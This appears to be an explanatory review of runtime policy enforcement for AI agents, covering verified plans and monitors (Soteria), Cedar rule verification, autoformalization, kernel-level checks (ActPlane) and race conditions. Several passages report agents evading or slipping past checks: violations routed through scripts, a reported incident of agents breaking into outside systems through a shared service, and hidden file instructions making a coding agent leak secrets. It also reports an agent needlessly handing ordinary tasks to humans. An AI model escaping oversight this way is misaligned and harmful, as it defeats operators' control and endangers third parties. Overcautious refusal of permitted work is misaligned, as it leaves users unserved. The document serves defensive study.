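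Some decisions, such as choosing among several suitable flights, need a language model's judgement. A plan can include such a decision as a step, with a condition that the answer must meet, for instance that every chosen flight has enough seats. The verifier assumes the condition holds, and Soteria checks it when the step runs. If the model's answers repeatedly fail the condition, the plan stops.

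### Why Soteria still needs a monitor

The verifier's proof applies only to the plan, and the agent might not follow the plan. Soteria normally gives the agent the plan as a flowchart, removes branches as results rule them out, and lets the agent choose which calls to make. A stricter mode allows only the plan's next step. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer asks to cancel one reservation and look up another. Strict mode blocks the lookup when the plan's next step is the cancellation, while the normal mode allows it because reading a record breaks no rule.

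If no plan passes every check after eight retries, Soteria uses the one that came closest and warns the agent about the rules it couldn't prove the plan follows.

For both reasons, a monitor checks every call against the tool's precondition and the rules. If the agent tries to cancel without checking for flown segments, the monitor blocks the call and returns an instruction to check first. The agent can then follow the flowchart back to a permitted path. After each call, the monitor also compares the result with the tool's postcondition. A mismatch ends the run, because the proofs relied on a contract that turned out to be wrong.

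When the task ends, the monitor also looks for unfinished duties, such as a file that the agent wrote but never read back.

### What each part contributed

He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The first row comes from their main experiment:

| Setup | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
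|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan and no checks | 29 | 34% | 25 | 28% |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same with the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification alone made little difference. It prevented three violations with each model, and GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 44% to 46%, a difference of one task. With sub-plans, nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification, yet 12 violations remained. Most of them probably occurred because the agent departed from its plan.

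The monitor brought violations to zero, and success rose too. The experiment doesn't show how much of that success depended on having a verified plan, because it includes no run with this monitor but without a plan. Such a run would also have tested whether a plan helps an agent recover after a block. In the flown-segment example, the agent can learn what to do from the monitor's message alone.

The nearest substitute is AgentSpec, the rule language with triggers and checks, which He and colleagues loaded with their own rules and ran without a plan. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, AgentSpec succeeded 50% of the time and Soteria 60%. Over five runs in which Soteria had only three planning retries, AgentSpec averaged 48.0% and Soteria 50.8%, with overlapping confidence intervals. For this model, the verified plan may add little to the success rate beyond what a monitor achieves, though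 AgentSpec still let through about four violations per run.

### Results on 207 tasks

The main experiment covered the 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks from the same benchmark, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, where agents carry out long jobs with files, databases and other software. Besides AgentSpec, He and colleagues compared Soteria with a language model that judged each call and with a second rule-based monitor. In the table, "best alternative" is the highest success rate among these three and the unguarded agent:

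| Model and tasks | Completed, unguarded | Success, unguarded | Success, best alternative | Success, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, airline | 52.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, airline | 58.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
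| Gemini 3 Flash, retail | 37.7% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, retail | 38.6% | 31.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Toolathlon | 14.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Toolathlon | 16.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

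Soteria had the highest success rate in every row and no violations in any, so its success rate equals its completion rate.

The largest gain, with Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks, came mostly from making the agent less hesitant. In one task, the unguarded agent identified the customer and found the order and the replacement product, but then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. It made such transfers in 23 tasks that required a database change. A plan that specifies the next call helps prevent these transfers, even though no safety rule is involved.

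The unguarded retail results are surprisingly low. In the Agent-C experiments by Kamath and colleagues, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, running with no checks, completed 76.5% of retail tasks without a violation. The two teams used different versions of the benchmark and different rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But He and colleagues also ran the models at a low reasoning setting, which may have weakened the unguarded agents and left more room for a plan to improve results.

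On the airline and retail tasks, Soteria also cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the unguarded agent, because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost 80 cents instead of 32. The planner typically took 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, and occasionally almost 8. Each Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent on these tasks with all four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43, though part of that saving may come from jobs that ended early.

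### Does safety cost usefulness?

He and colleagues conclude that agents can be made safer without becoming less useful, and their airline and retail results support this. Soteria completed more tasks than the unguarded agent in all eight comparisons, even counting the tasks the unguarded agent completed while breaking a rule.

On Toolathlon, the two strongest agents completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without a guard. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 13 of the 43 tasks (30.2%) to 8 (18.6%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 7 to 4. Success rose only because most of the unguarded completions had broken a rule. For Opus, 5 of the 13 were free of violations.

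Whether 8 clean completions are better than 13 mixed ones depends on the rules. Some of the 41 Toolathlon rules prevent serious damage, such as deleting a whole database. Others require routine checks, such as listing a folder before writing to it or reading a file back afterwards. Writing without these checks was the most common violation. A company that cares mainly about correct files might prefer the unguarded agent and put hard limits only on destructive commands. One that needs every file verified would choose Soteria and accept fewer completed tasks.

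### What zero violations means

As in the Agent-C tests, the monitor enforced the same formulas used to count violations, so a result of zero was largely guaranteed. The researchers also corrected some badly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the zero applies to rules they had revised after seeing how the agents behaved. The completion rates are better evidence because they come from the benchmarks' own scoring.

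Several formulas are also looser than the airline's policy. The policy allows an insured customer to cancel only if the insurance covers the reason, but the formula accepts any insured booking. The airline pays compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount for both. No formula requires the customer's confirmation of a change, because the rules cover only tool calls. An agent could break the written policy in any of these ways and still count as fully conformant.

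The scoring can also count a violation in a run that ended correctly. In one airline task, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The unguarded agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without the required check for flown segments. The benchmark gave the run full marks, which suggests that neither trip had begun and that the benchmark's reference solution also includes the upgrade. He and colleagues count the missing check as a violation and call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but none of their 24 airline formulas forbids the upgrade. If the agent looked up the upgraded booking and checked for flown segments, Soteria's monitor would let it cancel that reservation.

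## How written policies are turned into code

Software can detect many faults in an encoded rule, such as malformed code or conflicts with other rules. But a well-formed rule can still differ in meaning from the written one, and detecting that takes someone who knows what the organisation intended. Several of Soteria's formulas, for example, were valid code but looser than the airline policy they were based on. The distinction between a valid rule and an accurate one matters more now that language models do much of the translating, a process called autoformalization, because a model's code usually looks competent even when it has changed the rule.

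### One sentence, two encodings

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe an ambiguity in Ryanair's refund policy. Passengers may be entitled to a refund if their flight's scheduled departure slips by at least five hours. The sentence doesn't settle whether this includes passengers who waited and then flew, although the policy does spell out that condition in other cases. In Cedar, the two readings might look like this:

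```
// Broad reading
permit (principal, action == Action::"RefundTicket", resource)
when { resource.delayMinutes >= 300 };

// Narrow reading
permit (principal, action == Action::"RefundTicket", resource)
when { resource.delayMinutes >= 300 && !resource.travelled };
```

| Passenger | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Six-hour delay, did not fly | allow | allow |
| Six-hour delay, flew anyway | allow | deny |
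| Four-hour delay, did not fly | deny | deny |

Both rules are valid code and fit the sentence, but they give opposite results for the passenger who flew. A tester who tried only the other two passengers would miss the difference. The airline has to choose one reading and, ideally, then rewrite the sentence.

Ambiguity is common even in sentences that researchers collected for translation into logic. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) presents a system that turns English requirements into formulas about the order of events. Before testing it, the researchers removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. The system then reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on the two most strictly filtered datasets. A company can't simply delete the ambiguous rules in its policy, so results on cleaned data probably overstate how well a model would translate a real policy.

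### What software can prove about a rule set

Cedar's validator checks rules against a schema, which lists the types of thing the rules can mention, their attributes, and the actions that apply to each. Part of the airline's schema might be:

```
entity Reservation {
  cabin: String,
  hasInsurance: Bool,
  anySegmentFlown?: Bool
};
```

The validator rejects a rule that misspells `cabin` or compares a duration in minutes with text. It also warns about rules that can never apply. If cancellations apply only to reservations, the condition `resource is Flight` in a cancellation rule is always false, so the rule has no effect.

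The question mark makes an attribute optional. As *Cedar* explains, a rule may read an optional attribute only after checking that it exists. The validator would therefore reject the airline's original rule against cancelling flown trips, which fails when the flown-segment field is missing. But a hurried developer might repair it like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"CancelReservation", resource)
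when { resource has anySegmentFlown && resource.anySegmentFlown };
```

This version passes validation and never raises an error, but it allows the cancellation when the field is missing, because the condition is then false. The safer version, which requires evidence that the trip is unused, also passes, and the validator has no information about which version the airline wants.

A second tool, the symbolic compiler, translates whole rule sets into logical formulas for a solver. It can compare two versions of a rule set over every possible request:

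```
same permissions:  no request is allowed by one version
                   and denied by the other

no wider:          no request is allowed by the new version
                   and denied by the old
```

If the solver finds such a request, it returns that request as a concrete example. *Cedar* describes a to-do list application that lets every user create lists and view their own, except that interns can't create any. A developer tries to combine the exception with the main rule. The solver finds an intern, Aaron, who could view his own lists under the old rules but can't under the new ones. Adding one condition fixes the mistake. In the paper's tests, encoding and solving such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

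According to *How We Built Cedar*, the encoding is sound, complete and decidable, which means the solver can in principle always reach an answer, finds every difference, and reports no false ones. This is a much stronger result than passing tests, but it covers only the rules, not the code that supplies their facts.

Suppose the airline extends its free cancellation period from 24 to 48 hours, but someone types 28,800 minutes instead of 2,880. The solver might return a request to cancel an uninsured economy booking made 30 hours ago. That request is newly allowed, as the airline intended, so the example doesn't reveal the typing error. The developer would need a narrower query, such as whether the new rules allow any request that the old ones denied for a booking more than 48 hours old.

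The same method can find rules that conflict or are redundant. AWS News' *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025) lists both checks among the features of an open-source toolkit from Amazon. Some conflicts are deliberate, because a `forbid` rule exists to override a `permit` rule. The useful warning is therefore about a `permit` rule that other rules override in every case.

A contradiction can also expose a bad translation. Ryanair's policy begins by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and lists exceptions much later. Amazon's software translated the exceptions as separate rules, so a passenger denied boarding was both ineligible and eligible for a refund. An and colleagues report that their solver flagged the contradiction and identified the two rules. A reader of the whole document could see that the later rule was an exception to the earlier one.

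### The Sondera pipeline

Mondl, Maisel and Brock at the company Sondera combine these checks with autoformalization in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. Their software first builds a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools, which keeps the rules from referring to tools or attributes that don't exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then drafts rules from the schema, the agent's instructions and the written policy.

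A deterministic critic built on Cedar's tools checks for syntax errors, schema mismatches, conflicting rules and rules with no effect. It returns any errors to the drafting model, which can retry up to three times. A model critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the rules match the policy, and a second pass by the same model reviews that assessment. The loop ends when the rules pass both critics.

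Only the model critic checks meaning, and it works from the same ambiguous sentences as the model that wrote the rules. If both treat the refund as only for passengers who didn't fly, the critic won't flag the rule, and the airline will never learn that the policy could be read another way.

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on the 88-rule medical policy from the study by Hong and colleagues. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy additional checks from that study's tool software into Cedar, because those checks didn't follow from the policy's text. They then replayed the recorded runs of Hong and colleagues' agents through the Cedar rules:

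| Recorded runs | Unsafe, by the earlier checks | Blocked by Cedar | Blocked, among runs with a write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, agent's own web requests | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary tasks, named tools | 23.0% | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary tasks, named tools and earlier checks | 0.0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Hostile tasks, agent's own web requests | 78.0% | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
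| Hostile tasks, named tools | 62.0% | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
| Hostile tasks, named tools and earlier checks | 0.0% | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

A write is an attempt to add something, such as a prescription, to a patient's record. A run counts as blocked if the rules denied at least one of its actions.

### What the block rates show

Mondl and colleagues fairly point out that the zeros in the table cover only the 23 rules for which Hong and colleagues had written checks. An agent could still have broken the other 65.

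The Cedar results don't show how often that happened, because a blocked action isn't necessarily a violation. The rules stopped 94% to 100% of the runs that contained a write, but a single rule forbidding all writes would have stopped 100%. The paper measured coverage but not whether the agent could still do its job, so its figures can't distinguish good enforcement from over-blocking. With the earlier checks in place, Hong and colleagues' agent had completed 67% of the ordinary tasks, and some of those probably required a write that Cedar blocked.

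The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, both require confirmation before a write. Both check the same flag, which is true only if the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed in their latest message. In a replay, the agent can't respond to a denial by asking for confirmation, though a live agent might have asked, received a yes and finished the task. The block rate is therefore weak evidence of how the rules would perform in a hospital.

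The paper states that Cedar's block rate was consistently higher than the unsafe rate from the earlier hand-written checks, but its results contradict this for agents that wrote their own web requests. On ordinary tasks, the earlier checks flagged 117 of 300 such runs and Cedar blocked 91. If both counts refer to the same runs, Cedar's supposedly broader rules missed at least 26 runs that the earlier checks had flagged. This may be partly because many of the Cedar rules apply only to named tools.

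The paper also doesn't report how many of the 88 rules its Cedar code covers. The published files contain 19 rules that cite the policy's text and 20 that cite Hong and colleagues' tool software. One Cedar rule may cover several written ones, so these counts don't show whether the coverage is broader. The researchers work for the company that built the pipeline, so an independent test on tasks with known permissible writes would be more convincing. They did publish every rule, which lets outsiders compare the code with the text.

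### Where the encoded rules drift from the text

Such a comparison turns up gaps between the written rules and what the code checks:

| Written rule | Encoded check | A case where they could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve only what's needed | Block requests for more than 50 records | The agent fetches 50 records to answer a question about one |
| After a tool error, stop and report it | Block the next call | The agent stops but doesn't tell the user |
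| Confirm an allergy review before prescribing | Search the user's messages for words such as "allergy" or "checked" | "I haven't checked her allergies" |
| Mark an order urgent only if the user says so | Search the user's messages for words such as "urgent" or "rush" | "This isn't urgent" |

For the allergy and urgency rules, the search happens in the software that prepares the facts. Cedar receives only a true-or-false flag, and neither its validator nor its solver checks whether the flag is correct. A patient with an unchecked allergy could therefore get a prescription even if every proof about the rules holds.

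Some rules are reasonable on their own but have odd effects when combined. One forbids ordering a service with the priority "stat", the medical term for immediately, unless the user asked for urgency. Another forbids any priority other than "stat". If a doctor wants a routine scan, the agent can't set any priority and has to leave it out. A check for contradictions would accept the pair because some orders satisfy both. The second rule came from Hong and colleagues' tool software, where it presumably suited the benchmark's tasks. It fired 280 times in the replay.

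According to a comment in the code, the researchers replaced an earlier rule that had blocked all "stat" orders, including those the user had requested. The AgentSpec rules that o1 wrote contained similar mistakes, and one banned watering houseplants. A syntax check won't catch these mistakes, though they are easy to understand once found.

### VeriGuard

*VeriGuard*, a system from Google, adds a proof to the generated code. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a request such as a ban on emails to addresses outside the company. One model call writes a policy function in Python, and another writes constraints that the function must satisfy. The system then asks the user about anything ambiguous. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible interpretation. After that, the system generates and runs test cases, and finally a program verifier called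 Nagini tries to prove a statement of this form:

```
{ recipients is a list of email addresses }
      policy function
{ if any recipient is outside the company, the result is "deny" }
```

The first line is the precondition and the last is the postcondition. The proof covers every possible list of addresses, which no set of tests could do. But a function that always returned "deny" would also satisfy this postcondition, so the constraints must also state when the function has to allow an email. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as good as the generated constraints, which the user has to check.

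At runtime, a language model reads the agent's input and output and fills in the function's arguments, a step the proof doesn't cover. The instructions to the model that writes the function include an example in which the agent must email Alex and Dona but has only a name for Dona. The expected answer lists an address for Dona anyway, on the same domain as Alex's. If Dona uses a private account, the verified function would check an invented company address and allow the email. When the proposed call already contains the real recipients, it would be safer to read them directly from the call.

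VeriGuard stopped every attack in the main experiment on Agent Security Bench, which tests agents against methods such as hidden instructions. A simpler defence, in which a language model judged compliance without writing any code, also stopped every attack. However, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks under attack when protected by VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% with the simpler defence. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the formal proof, so the benchmark can't measure what the proof contributes to security.

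VeriGuard's results depended heavily on how it intervened. Halting the offending tool call alone gave a success rate of 44.6%, while also asking the agent to make a new plan raised it to 63.3%. Asking for a new plan without halting the call let 11.9% of attacks succeed.

In a test of rules about what certain users may do on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of the forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were permissible. The mistakes could have come from the rules or from the arguments passed to the Python function, and a proof about the function would not reveal either kind.

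### Amazon's error rates

An and colleagues measured how often translation errors lead to wrong approvals. Their system, Automated Reasoning checks, is a commercial Amazon service that checks a chatbot's answers against a policy but doesn't check tool calls. A language model translates the policy into logic once, in advance. For each answer, three models separately translate the claims, and a solver checks whether the translations agree and whether the policy implies each claim. By default, the service approves a claim only if all three translations agree.

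The main test used policies that no person had checked after translation. It included 563 questions with answers, each run three times:

| Method | Wrongly approved, of 558 | Correctly approved, of 1,131 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, three translations | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended reasoning | 49 (8.8%) | 622 (55.0%) |

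The paper emphasises a "soundness" of 99.4%, defined as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. Precision, the share of approvals that were correct, was 94.4%, so roughly one approval in 18 was wrong. The system also withheld approval from about 85% of the answers it should have approved.

That may be acceptable for a chatbot in a regulated business, which can revise its answer or pass the question to a person. But an agent would be useless if its checker withheld approval from 85% of legitimate actions. The figures don't transfer directly to agents, since a tool call already has structured arguments and needs less translation than a paragraph of English. Speed is also an obstacle, because a check took 5 to 15 seconds on average, while a policy engine takes milliseconds.

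In a small case study of the Ryanair policy, human review reduced wrong approvals on 62 test statements from two to none and raised the share of valid statements approved from 25% to 45.5%. The reviewers spent several hours on this one policy. They had used about two-thirds of the test statements while revising it, so the improvement on new statements could be smaller.

### Comparing the code with the policy

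The most direct check is to go through the policy clause by clause. He and colleagues did this for Soteria after a model had drafted its formulas. They made sure every enforceable rule about changing data had at least one formula, and wrote the missing ones by hand. This check finds clauses with no formula, but it can miss a formula that captures only part of a clause. The airline's insurance clause, for example, had a formula that left out the reason for cancelling.

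Reviewers can also start from each rule and look for the clause that justifies it. Sondera's rules have source labels that make this easy. The label on the rule requiring "stat" priority points to a line of program code, so a reviewer would know to ask whether the hospital wants the rule.

Either kind of review takes a lot of work when the policy is long. Amazon's software turned a 274-page document into 1,467 rules. For reviewers who don't read logic, it displays each rule in English built from fixed templates such as "if … then …". A model could write smoother explanations, but it might describe the intended rule instead of the one in the file. Facts also need to be named carefully, and AWS warns its customers that the model may misinterpret variables with vague descriptions.

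### Test cases

A test case works best if someone responsible for the policy decides the expected verdict before seeing the code. The airline has to notice the ambiguity when it decides whether the passenger who flew six hours late should get a refund. A developer who reads the finished rule may accept its result without noticing the ambiguity.

Pairs of test cases that differ in one fact are especially useful. For the cancellation rule, one pair would be bookings 1,440 and 1,441 minutes old, and another would be two trips that are identical except that one has a flown segment. Each `permit` rule needs a case that only it allows, and each `forbid` rule needs a case that only it stops. Otherwise, another rule may produce the right verdict and hide a fault in the rule being tested.

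Software can suggest test cases that people overlook. Amazon's service uses its solver to generate them from the encoded rules. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a system, built at Plurai, that turns a policy into a program combining Python with narrow questions for small models. Other models then search for inputs on which the program probably departs from the policy, either in a single clause or in the way clauses combine. A stronger model reads the full policy and labels each input, and the system revises the program.

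Mazza and Levi's approach works for policies that no solver can handle, but it gives no formal guarantees. The labels also depend on how the stronger model interprets the policy. The model can expose a forgotten exception, but if a sentence has two reasonable meanings, it will label every case according to one of them. A company could use the generated cases but have its own staff label those that involve a disputed clause.

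### Replays and audits

Replaying old traces shows which of the possible differences between two rule sets occur in practice. A developer runs last month's recorded calls through the new rules and reviews every call whose verdict changed. If the new rules would have blocked 300 refunds that staff considered correct, something is wrong with the rules, even if they passed validation.

A replay is reliable only up to the first changed verdict in a trace. After a new denial, a live agent would have done something else, so the rest of the recording no longer applies. Old traces also contain few rare but serious events, and none involving a tool that the company added yesterday. The solver's comparison covers those cases but doesn't show how often they arise.

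Once the rules are in use, someone should regularly review a sample of each rule's denials and count the false blocks. An overall average can hide a very bad rule, such as the baggage gate in Reddy and colleagues' experiment, whose rejections were correct only 5% of the time. Cedar makes it easy to sort denials by rule because its response lists the `forbid` rules that caused a denial and any rules that raised an error. When a request is denied by default, there is no `forbid` rule to list, so reviewers should group those denials by tool and look for a missing `permit` rule.

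The reviewers also need a sample of allowed actions, because they can't tell that a rule is too loose by reading only denials. For the allergy rule, a clinician could read the conversations behind 50 approved prescriptions. If one conversation contains "I haven't checked her allergies", the word search is at fault, and the hospital has to fix that code and add the sentence to its tests.

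## Whether the check sees every action and the true state

Even if the airline has encoded its cancellation policy correctly, a forbidden cancellation can still go through if the request takes a route with no check or if the policy engine receives outdated or false facts.

### Every action, by every route

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed complete mediation among eight design principles for secure systems. It requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It also requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request.

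The airline's agent can change the database only through six tools, and the harness runs all of them, so one check in the harness can cover every change. A coding agent is harder to cover because one of its tools runs arbitrary commands. A command that runs a project's tests may start dozens of other programs, each of which can write files or open network connections, but a check on tool calls examines only the original command. Actions can escape the check even without an attacker, since these programs may be an ordinary part of a project that nobody has read in full.

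*ZeroGate* (2026), a paper on checks for agent software, says a gate must also cover retries, background workers and calls made with other credentials. It warns against counting a log as a check. Many companies first run a gate in "shadow" mode, where it records the verdicts it would have given but doesn't block any actions. This can expose badly written rules. Before relying on the gate, an operator should try to reach the protected service directly with the agent's own credentials, then switch the gate off and confirm that the protected actions stop.

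Designers can miscount the paths that a check must cover. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds tool checks into an operating system, claimed that its software mediated all 123 paths between agents and the system. The author withdrew the claim after a recount. The software had 59 paths and mediated 43 of them, although it did mediate every tool call.

### Four places for the check

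An organisation can put the enforcement point in the agent framework, in a gateway that several agents share, in the operating system, or in the service that receives the request. Each place gives access to different information:

| Place | What a check there can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The conversation, the plan, and each proposed call | What a tool does after it starts |
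| Tool gateway | Calls from every agent connected to it | Calls that don't pass through it, and usually the conversation |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made on that machine | The reason for an action, and its effect inside a remote service |
| Receiving service | Every request to change its records, and their current contents | Whether the customer agreed, and what influenced the agent |

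*AgentKernel* (2026) describes the trade-off between checking actions in the framework and in the operating system. The operating system cannot distinguish a file write that follows from the user's request from one caused by a planted instruction. A check on the proposed call can consider where the instruction came from, but it cannot control the programs that the tool then starts. AgentKernel combines the two by first evaluating the call to determine which system operations to permit, then having the operating system restrict the tool and everything it starts to those operations.

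The airline's booking system is the best place for the rule about flown trips, because every request that involves a booking ends there, whichever program sent it. The rule that the customer must say yes still belongs in the harness. When another company owns the receiving service, the airline may have to settle for a coarser control, such as a credential that can read bookings but not change them.

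### ActPlane: rules in the operating system

Zheng and colleagues, whose study of instruction files for coding agents found many rules about order and data flow, built ActPlane to enforce such rules inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A rule applies to the agent's process tree, which consists of the agent's own program, every program it starts, and every program those start in turn. In simplified notation, one rule is:

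```
stop    any attempt to save changes to the project's history
unless  the tests have run and passed
since   the last edit to a source file
```

An earlier test run doesn't satisfy the rule if the agent has edited the code since. ActPlane also attaches labels to programs and files, and passes the labels on when one program starts another or reads a file. A rule can therefore stop a program that has read a password file from connecting to the network, however many steps come between the read and the connection.

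The agent can write some of the rules itself, because it can find out which command runs the tests in a particular project. A manipulated agent might write rules that loosen its own limits, so ActPlane gives higher authority to every rule loaded before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions for itself and the programs it starts, but it can't remove or weaken a higher-authority rule, or create a label that would trigger one of that rule's exceptions. If an attacker takes over the agent, the worst result is that it adds no restrictions of its own.

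In a test on 190 recorded coding sessions, 114 of which broke a rule, ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three alternatives that check tool calls detected 34% to 40%. All the systems did about equally well when the agent broke the rule directly, but ActPlane did better when the violation happened inside a script or another program. Zheng and colleagues built two-thirds of the violations that way, so the size of the overall gap depends on their choice of cases. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sessions that obeyed the rules, mostly because a language model had written the rule too broadly. It slowed a replay of typical agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded.

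A larger test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that an agent can complete only by doing something unsafe, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. A language model wrote rules for each task from its description, and ActPlane loaded them with higher authority. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. With ActPlane, the operating system stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of those tasks, or 74%.

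The other 28 fell into three groups. In some, the harm was a chat message, which involves no operation that a kernel rule could forbid. In others, the agent wrote harmful text into a file it was allowed to write, and ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents. The rest were changes inside another service, such as an upload or a database edit. For these, the model had written a suitable rule, but the kernel checks didn't cover the route the agent took. The airline's forbidden cancellations would be similarly hard to stop, because a cancellation and a flight-status lookup may both leave the machine as encrypted messages to the same server.

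The 74% probably overstates the protection against hidden attacks. The model that wrote the rules was given this benchmark's task descriptions, which ask for the harmful action, so it could write rules against that action. An instruction hidden in an email that the agent opens during a task would not appear in the description. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it, and a benchmark of harmful requests can't measure how much ordinary work such rules would interrupt.

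### Boundaries with gaps

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, discusses a serious failure of complete mediation. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, agents with some safeguards switched off broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, without direction from an outside attacker. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections, but a shared service inside the boundary could make outside requests for them.

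The paper describes isolation and network limits, not a policy engine, so the incident isn't evidence about encoded rules themselves. But a policy engine depends on the same kind of boundary. If an agent can reach the booking database without going through the enforcement point, the engine never receives the request.

The paper argues that this boundary failed for identifiable reasons, which established security principles cover, and that the remedy is to apply those principles to shared services and indirect routes too. This is its response to some people's conclusion from such incidents that no outside control will contain a capable enough model. The paper's reading of this incident is fair, but naming the missing principle afterwards is easier than finding the gap in advance. The paper acknowledges that such boundaries are difficult to build and validate, particularly around large general-purpose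 services. A more capable agent is also likely to find more of the remaining gaps.

Complete mediation doesn't help if the rule itself is wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it exempted one network command by mistake. Instructions hidden in a file could make the agent leak secrets with that command. The paper reviews 11 attacks on agents, including this one, and finds that data flowed somewhere it shouldn't have in all 11, but that mediation was incomplete in only three.

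### The gap between check and use

Saltzer and Schroeder also warned about systems that remember the result of a check, because the permission may change afterwards. Any check that runs before the action has a version of this problem, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The fact that the program checked can change before the program acts on it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, and a change between the two could have made the later call wrong. They identified these possible failures by hand and did not observe them happening. They also combined pairs of tools into single operations, so the model didn't have to run between the two calls. In the workplace chat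 tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. A shorter gap makes accidents rarer, but another program can still change the record during it.

### Two refunds at once

Suppose a customer paid $100 for an order and complains by both chat and email. Two agents handle the complaints at the same time, and one proposes a refund of $70 while the other proposes $50. The rule says that total refunds must not exceed the price paid. Here is what can happen if the check and the refund are separate steps:

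| Time in seconds | Chat agent, $70 | Email agent, $50 | Refunds on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Check reads $0 refunded | | $0 |
| 0.02 | | Check reads $0 refunded | $0 |
| 0.05 | $70 is within $100: allow | | $0 |
| 0.07 | | $50 is within $100: allow | $0 |
| 0.40 | Refund runs | | $70 |
| 0.45 | | Refund runs | $120 |

Both verdicts were correct for the facts that the engine had, but the shop has paid out $20 too much. If the shop keeps the money in its own system, as store credit for instance, it can prevent this by making the check part of the update:

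```
add 50 to the refunded amount
only if the refunded amount + 50 is at most the price paid
```

The database runs both lines as one atomic step, so no other change can come between them. At 0.45 seconds, the refunded amount is already $70, so the condition fails and nothing changes. The email agent can then offer the remaining $30.

If a separate payment company sends the money, the shop can reserve the amount first. In one atomic step, the chat agent's check confirms that $70 is available and puts it on hold, so only $30 is left when the email agent's check runs. The hold becomes a refund if the payment succeeds and is released if it fails. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a prototype that keeps such reservations in database transactions. The payment company could also recheck the amount itself and refuse any refund that would exceed the original charge.

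Locking the order from the first read until the refund would also work, but a language model may take many seconds to choose its next step, and anyone else who needs the order would have to wait. *CoAgent* (2026) argues that both classical database methods, locking records in advance and checking for conflicts at the end, work poorly for agents.

### Which changes should stop an action

A cautious system could refuse to act whenever a record has changed since the agent read it. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), a different team from ActPlane's, measured the downside of that caution on 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. In their main test, a second program changed the stored data just before the agent's update. Some changes, such as a withdrawn approval, made the update unsafe, while others, such as a new audit note, were harmless.

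| Check | Unsafe updates, share of all trials | Blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
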